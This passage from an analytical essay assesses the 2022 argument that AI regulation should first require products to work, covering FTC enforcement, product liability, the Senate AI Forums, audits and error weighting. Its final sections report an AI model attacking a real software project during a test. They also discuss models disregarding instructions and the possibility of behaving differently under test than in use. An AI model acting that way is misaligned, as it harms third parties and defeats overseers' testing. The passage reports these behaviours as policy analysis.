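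The FTC's priorities also depend on who runs it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to review its past orders and seek changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the first FTC action to carry out the plan. The FTC normally has five commissioners, but only two were in office to make the decision, according to Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* (2025).

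The reversal alone does little to weaken the 2022 argument. Rytr's product worked, and the original complaint rested mainly on what customers might do with it. The FTC now objects that the complaint never alleged that Rytr had deceived anyone or knew that its users would. A more important change is what DiResta calls a "dual approach", in which the agency still pursues false statements about AI but has cut back on enforcement over what the products can do. The agency therefore still uses its deception power, but it is much less likely to bring an unfairness case against a broken product that nobody has oversold.

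### Product liability

Product liability covers people who never bought or used the product, and it does not depend on advertising. But Raji and colleagues wrote in 2022 that defective software had never led to a product liability verdict, and they identified three obstacles.

Product liability law developed around tangible goods, and courts had not settled whether software on its own is a "product". Software failures have also tended to make people lose money or work rather than injure them, and courts usually leave purely economic losses to contract law. The legal scholar Bryan Choi identified a deeper difficulty with how courts judge a design, which they do partly by weighing the cost of further testing against the harm it would prevent. No amount of testing can guarantee that complex software has no bugs, so courts have trouble saying how much would have been enough.

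Raji and colleagues reply that their cases involve basic failures, not obscure bugs, and that a court can recognise these without deciding how much testing is reasonable. They point to the malfunction doctrine, which lets a claimant prove a defect with circumstantial evidence when a product "fails to perform its manifestly intended function". For example, if a new car's brakes fail on the first drive, the claimant does not have to identify the faulty part.

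The doctrine works less well for systems that make predictions. Brakes should never fail, but everyone expects a sepsis model to miss some patients, so one missed patient does not prove a defect. A claimant would need the model's error rate, a standard to compare it with, and evidence that an alert would have changed the treatment. The doctrine fits better where a system fails at something it should always do, such as sounding an alarm when there is smoke.

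The 2022 statement was too strong for software inside machines. An Oklahoma jury found against Toyota in 2013 over a crash that the claimants blamed on throttle software, and in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla partly responsible for a death involving its Autopilot system. The law is moving more slowly for stand-alone software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no verdict. Because the chatbot did keep its user engaged, the case also concerned missing safeguards more than a failure to work.

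The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage, a rule close to the malfunction doctrine. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data. It does not cover purely economic loss, so a European in Brian Russell's position could not use it to recover wrongly seized tax refunds.

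### Vague claims and general-purpose models

A seller can avoid making false claims by claiming less. Workado may keep selling its detector as long as it makes only claims about effectiveness that it can support. The order does cover implied claims, and the name "AI Content Detector" surely implies that the product detects AI content. Yet the FTC prescribed the wording of the email to customers, which uses that name and encourages them to keep using the tool.

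Cautious advertising has some value, because a hospital told only that a model "may assist" its staff has reason to ask for test results. It does not help people such as benefit claimants, who have no say in the purchase. Implied warranties apply even when the seller promises nothing, but US sellers can usually disclaim them with a conspicuous "as is" notice. People who are physically injured can still sue under product liability law. For someone who loses money because a cautiously advertised product works badly, US consumer law offers little beyond the FTC's power to act against unfair practices, which the agency is now reluctant to use.

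A general-purpose model that drafts poems, code and medical advice has no single job, so a court could not easily name its "ordinary purpose" for a warranty claim. The FTC attempted a general answer in July 2026 with its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the agency reasons that because companies market AI as accurate and objective, secretly steering its output towards other goals may deceive users. Companies could protect themselves by disclosing those goals prominently.

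The draft generally doesn't cover errors caused by the limits of the technology, although a company that misstates how often they occur may still be deceiving its customers. The draft mainly addresses ideology and state laws against algorithmic discrimination, which the FTC fears will push developers to make their systems less accurate.

That fear contains a version of the functionality assumption. The ACLU calls the choice between accuracy and non-discrimination a false dichotomy. It gives the example of a LinkedIn algorithm that favoured men because they looked for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Correcting for that would make the recommendations more accurate and fairer. The law firm ZwillGen objects in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) that the FTC misunderstands what "accurate" means for such systems. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) of the Electronic Frontier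 Foundation, a digital rights group, argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

A better answer is to judge the use instead of the model. The Norwegian students had described their detector as a tool for academic text, and it did well on that. Workado gave it a new purpose and claimed a false accuracy figure, so the FTC was right to pursue the company. Similarly, a company that sells a chatbot as a lawyer has named a job that others can test it on. But this approach doesn't cover general-purpose chatbots whose makers don't guarantee them for any use, and many people now use AI in this form.

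### Duties to test before use

Most of these remedies apply after a sale or an injury, but some newer rules require evidence earlier. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. They must stop using one that does not comply, unless a senior official grants a waiver. These duties do not depend on what a vendor claims, and they protect people who never chose the product. But the memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it would not have applied to Michigan's agencies.

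The EU's AI Act also applies to private companies. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or to decide on public benefits, must test them against metrics chosen in advance, achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and state that level in the instructions. Sellers therefore can't avoid accountability for accuracy by making no claim about it, although "appropriate" doesn't set a specific minimum. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

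Organisations can also act without a legal duty. Raji and colleagues recommend technical standards like those for the safety of car electronics, and internal audits modelled on aerospace, where engineers list the ways a component could fail before anyone uses it. They acknowledge that companies have a conflict of interest when they audit themselves and rarely publish what they find. Procurement is more promising, because the buyer can set the test and withhold payment. Michigan could have made payment for MiDAS depend on how many of its fraud findings were confirmed by manual review.

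## How did the argument fare in the Senate and with critics?

In 2023 the US Senate began considering new AI laws. That autumn, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and three colleagues held nine private meetings called AI Insight Forums. Raji was a guest at the first, on 13 September, and had a chance to put the argument to senators in person. According to Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, the 22 guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, and about 60 percent were public figures from well-known technology companies. More than 65 senators came, but they could not ask questions, and reporters could not attend.

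Raji described the meeting in an interview with MIT Technology Review (Ryan-Mosely, *An Inside Look at Congress's First AI Regulation Forum*, 2023). She said she had tried to fact-check executives' claims about AI, using examples from medicine, and had an exchange with Musk about driverless cars. She called for audits and evaluation by third parties but doubted that the senators had taken the point. The next month she published an essay in The Atlantic, *AI's Present Matters More Than Its Imagined Future*.

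Raji had already studied driverless cars in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), which the pair seem to have written around 2020. The paper examines two fatal crashes. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida after failing to distinguish its white side from the sky. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona who was crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Federal investigators put most of the blame on the companies' safety measures. Uber's managers could review how their test drivers behaved but rarely did, and Tesla's method of checking for hands on the wheel did not keep drivers attentive. A car that usually drives well can be dangerous because its driver stops watching the road.

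Schumer gave a more positive account of the Forum. Speaking outside the room, in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, he said that everyone had come out "exhilarated" and that every guest had raised a hand when he asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. Guests could agree to that without supporting a requirement that AI products work.

Raji's call for audits rested on a plan she had presented in 2021. *Radical Proposal*, published by Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), describes the plan's three parts. A national incident-reporting system would show which products to audit first. An independent board would certify auditors, set their standards and oversee their work. Regulators would then make companies give certified auditors access to data. This requirement matters most when a company doesn't want to find out or disclose how badly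 its product performs.

Some people who share Raji's aims think audits are the wrong place to start. In AI Now Institute's *Big Tech Moves Fast. DC Doesn’t*, Sarah Myers West, the institute's managing director, objected that audits leave under-resourced outsiders to police some of the world's richest companies. She called this "a fairly weak foundation". Legal access to data would help these auditors but would not fund their work.

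### Narayanan's minimum performance requirements

The fourth Forum, on 1 November, came closer to the question of whether AI works. Sixteen guests had two hours to discuss "high impact" uses such as lending and healthcare. They included Seth Hain, a senior vice-president at Epic, the company behind the sepsis model, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. Narayanan told Miller that the question for some types of AI was "do they work for anyone?", because they don't seem to work at all.

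In his written statement, *The urgent need for accountability in predictive AI*, Narayanan (2023) focused on systems that forecast what a person will do or what will happen to them. He argued that the accuracy of these systems is inherently limited. For example, whether someone repays a loan depends partly on events that nobody can know when the lender decides, such as a later illness. Translation does not have this limit because the system is given the whole sentence to translate.

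His evidence came from several fields. Tools that predict reoffending score around 70 percent, and a formula using only a defendant's age and number of past arrests does as well. He knew of no peer-reviewed validation of any automated hiring tool. Outside researchers had audited two of the leading ones for bias, but those audits did not cover whether the tools worked. In Toronto, officials used an AI tool to decide when a public beach was safe for swimming. On most days when they declared the water safe, it was not. The tool was not meant to be used on its own, but the officials never questioned it.

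Narayanan asked Congress to set standards for efficacy and to consider "minimum performance requirements" for especially consequential decisions. He wanted outside auditors to keep evaluating products after release, and he thought existing agencies could do all this without a new regulator. Minimum requirements go further than requiring AI to work as claimed, because a seller could not meet them by claiming less.

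Choosing what to measure is difficult, as Narayanan's own figures show. He gave the sepsis model's "accuracy" as 63 percent, "barely better than the flip of a coin", and explained in a footnote that he meant its AUROC. Measured as the share of patients classified correctly, the model's accuracy in the Michigan study was about 80 percent. A useless model that never flagged anyone would have scored 93 percent, enough to pass a legal minimum of 90 percent that Epic's model would have failed.

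A minimum AUROC would avoid that problem, but whether a model passed could depend on how the regulator scored it. In the Tufts study, Epic's second version would pass a threshold of 0.8 if the regulator used one score per hospitalisation, but fail if it scored the model hour by hour. For products that predict reoffending, a better test might be whether they beat the two-factor formula, since a court has no reason to buy one that doesn't. Narayanan left such details to each sector, which seems right, but what the requirement achieved would depend on them.

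### What came out of the Forums

In May 2024, the four senators who hosted the Forums published a roadmap, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, that took up part of the argument. They wrote that existing consumer-protection and civil-rights law must apply effectively to AI, and that regulators should be able to get the information they need to enforce it. They supported testing AI before federal agencies buy it and work on standards for commercial audits. They also asked committees to consider "case-by-case requirements" for high-risk uses, including testing and evaluation.

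The senators encouraged companies not to release AI systems that fail to meet industry standards, but proposed no minimum level of performance, which leaves industry to set it. They asked committees to develop an analytical framework for deciding when to require evaluation before release. They were more specific about funding, endorsing at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation.

They also approached risk differently from Raji. They wanted rules that focus on the capabilities of AI systems. Such rules suit dangers that grow as AI improves, but would miss a product like MiDAS, which was dangerous because it worked badly. Schumer had opened the eighth Forum by giving each guest thirty seconds to state their probability of doom.

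*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) reports that some companies praised the roadmap, but civil-society groups were almost uniformly negative. Myers West and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute called the Forums a "stalling tactic" and asked for rules requiring companies to show their products are safe before releasing them. Cody Venzke of the ACLU complained that tenant-screening tools still attached criminal and eviction records to the wrong people, as had happened to Davone Jackson. He wanted the law to require audits and to make users retire a system if they could not reduce its harms.

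Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of that month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Under Raji's plan, an independent board would certify the auditors and regulators would secure their access, but under this agreement participation is voluntary and the companies hire the auditors themselves. The agreement covers only six large developers, and most of the failures in the 2022 paper involved products from other companies or government agencies.

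### Systems that work and still do harm

Some harmful uses of AI depend on the AI working well. At the fourth Forum, the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI described how Ukraine had used its software to identify Russian soldiers. A labour leader replied that such tools had also been used to monitor workers and identify protesters. Better software would identify more protesters. A critic could add that certifying such a product as accurate would make it look respectable and make it harder to oppose.

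A healthcare tool that Narayanan described to the senators is a harder case. Optum, a health-services company, sold hospitals software that predicts how much a patient's care will cost. The hospitals used these predictions to decide which patients to prioritise for help. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the software was less likely to prioritise a Black patient than an equally sick White one. The hospitals blamed Optum, which answered that its tool predicted costs accurately, as designed.

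If Optum was right, the software worked as claimed. But hospitals used it to find the patients who most needed help, and it failed at that because past spending is a poor measure of need. Raji and colleagues' broad idea of functionality covers this failure, but a rule that only requires software to work as its seller claims could allow it.

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Narayanan took the argument further in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They examined eight consequential uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their future, and concluded that these uses fail on their own terms in ways that redesign cannot easily fix. They also argued that a good prediction need not produce a good decision. Even if a court could predict perfectly which defendants will miss a hearing, it might do better to send them reminders than to jail them, and testing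 the accuracy of the predictions would not reveal this. Wang and her colleagues would put the burden on developers to show that such a system is not harmful.

Raji and colleagues can reply to this objection that they call functionality "a necessary first step" towards protecting people and never say it is enough. This is logically sound, since requiring a system to work does not endorse every use of it. In practice, though, institutions often stop at the test they have. Auditors of hiring tools checked only the four-fifths rule, and auditors with an accuracy test could likewise check only accuracy. The objection therefore supports keeping other tests alongside the functionality test. It is still a poor reason to drop the functionality test, since nobody subjected to facial recognition is better off if it also identifies the wrong people.

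### Whose errors count

Raji and colleagues hope that questions about performance will be easier to settle than ethical ones, but deciding how much each kind of error matters is itself an ethical question. They partly accept this in their discussion of design failures, where they call the choice of which errors to avoid "normative". Raji and Dobbe also want the people a system affects to help decide what it must do, so that the decision does not rest with a few developers and entrepreneurs.

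Suppose that 50 of 1,000 benefit claimants are cheating, and an agency can choose between two tools or use neither.

| Option | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Honest people accused | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 40 | 10 | 95 | 105 |
| Tool B | 20 | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| No tool | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Tool B makes the fewest errors, but only if a missed fraud and a false accusation count equally. Let a missed fraud cost 1 and a false accusation cost *w*. The total costs are then:

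- Tool A: 10 + 95*w*
- Tool B: 30 + 19*w*
- No tool: 50

Tool A is best if *w* is below about 0.26, and Tool B is best from there up to about 1.05. Above that, the agency should use neither. So two people who agree on every number in the table could still disagree about the tools. Someone who thinks a false accusation is only a tenth worse than a missed fraud will conclude that neither tool is worth using, while an official who cares mainly about recovering money may conclude that Tool A works very well.

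This weakens the claim that there is nothing to weigh when a product is broken, at least for products of middling quality. Measurement is still useful, because without the table the two of them could not tell where they disagreed, and the official might still believe that Tool A accuses hardly any honest people. Some results, such as those of MiDAS, also leave little room for disagreement over values.

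### Systems that work too well

The 2022 paper looks most dated in what it says about highly capable AI. Raji and colleagues called fears of losing control of AI "extremely premature", and wrote that anyone who fears AI will work too well must first assume that it works at all. By late 2026 that assumption often held. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner described how one engineer supervising an AI model had translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that an Anthropic model had attacked a real software project during a test.

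The charge of criti-hype has also become less convincing here. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2025) defends thinking ahead about frontier AI against the complaint that it feeds hype and distracts from present harms, provided people are modest about what they know and look no further than a defined technological horizon. The eighth Forum also gave reason to doubt that fear of AI mainly serves its sellers. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned of the danger, told Miller that the guests who put the probability of doom at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI.

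Capable systems can still be unreliable. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86 percent when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The researchers built the questions from ones that some model had already got wrong, so everyday questions would probably give better results. But small error rates add up. An agent that gets each step right 97 percent of the time, and cannot correct its mistakes, will complete a 20-step task only 54 percent of the time.

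Ordinary users also encounter this problem. In November 2026, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* reported that 14 percent of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated in a test of seven chatbots. The rate was about one in ten for ChatGPT and one in three for Claude, though Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive in part of the test. Finding an election date is much easier than proving the local smoothing conjecture, so success at hard tasks is a poor guide to whether a product can do an easy one.

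The remaining case is a capable system that disregards its instructions. Raji and colleagues thought that fear of such systems assumes the industry can make AI carry out any clearly stated objective and only has to choose the right one. That is true of one version of the fear, but in another, developers state the objective clearly and the system does something else. In the 2016 paper that Raji and Dobbe revisited, Dario Amodei and others defined an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind and the system "produced harmful and unexpected results", which is close to a definition of functionality failure. For example, a coding agent that attacks a stranger's project has failed at its job, even if the attack is skilful.

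Raji's later work fits this reading. According to her CV, she co-wrote the International AI Safety Report and California's report on frontier AI policy, both in 2025, and advises Canada's AI safety institute. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025), which she also co-wrote, treats performance and safety together and argues that developers are poor at predicting either in real use. It calls for tests that reflect real conditions, measures that researchers keep refining, and institutions to support the work. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, makes a related argument for regulating present harms first, on the grounds that governments that screened models for those harms before release would have a better chance of spotting the dangerous ones.

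Even if disobedience counts as a functionality failure, the rest of the 2022 argument does not necessarily apply to it. A model that can translate half a million lines of code has obvious benefits, so regulators would have to weigh them against the danger. Disobedience may also be much harder to detect than the faults in MiDAS. If a model disregards its instructions once in 10,000 tasks, a tester who checks 300 has a 97 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. To have a 95 percent chance of catching it, the tester would need to check about 30,000 tasks, and the model would have to behave in the test as it does in use.
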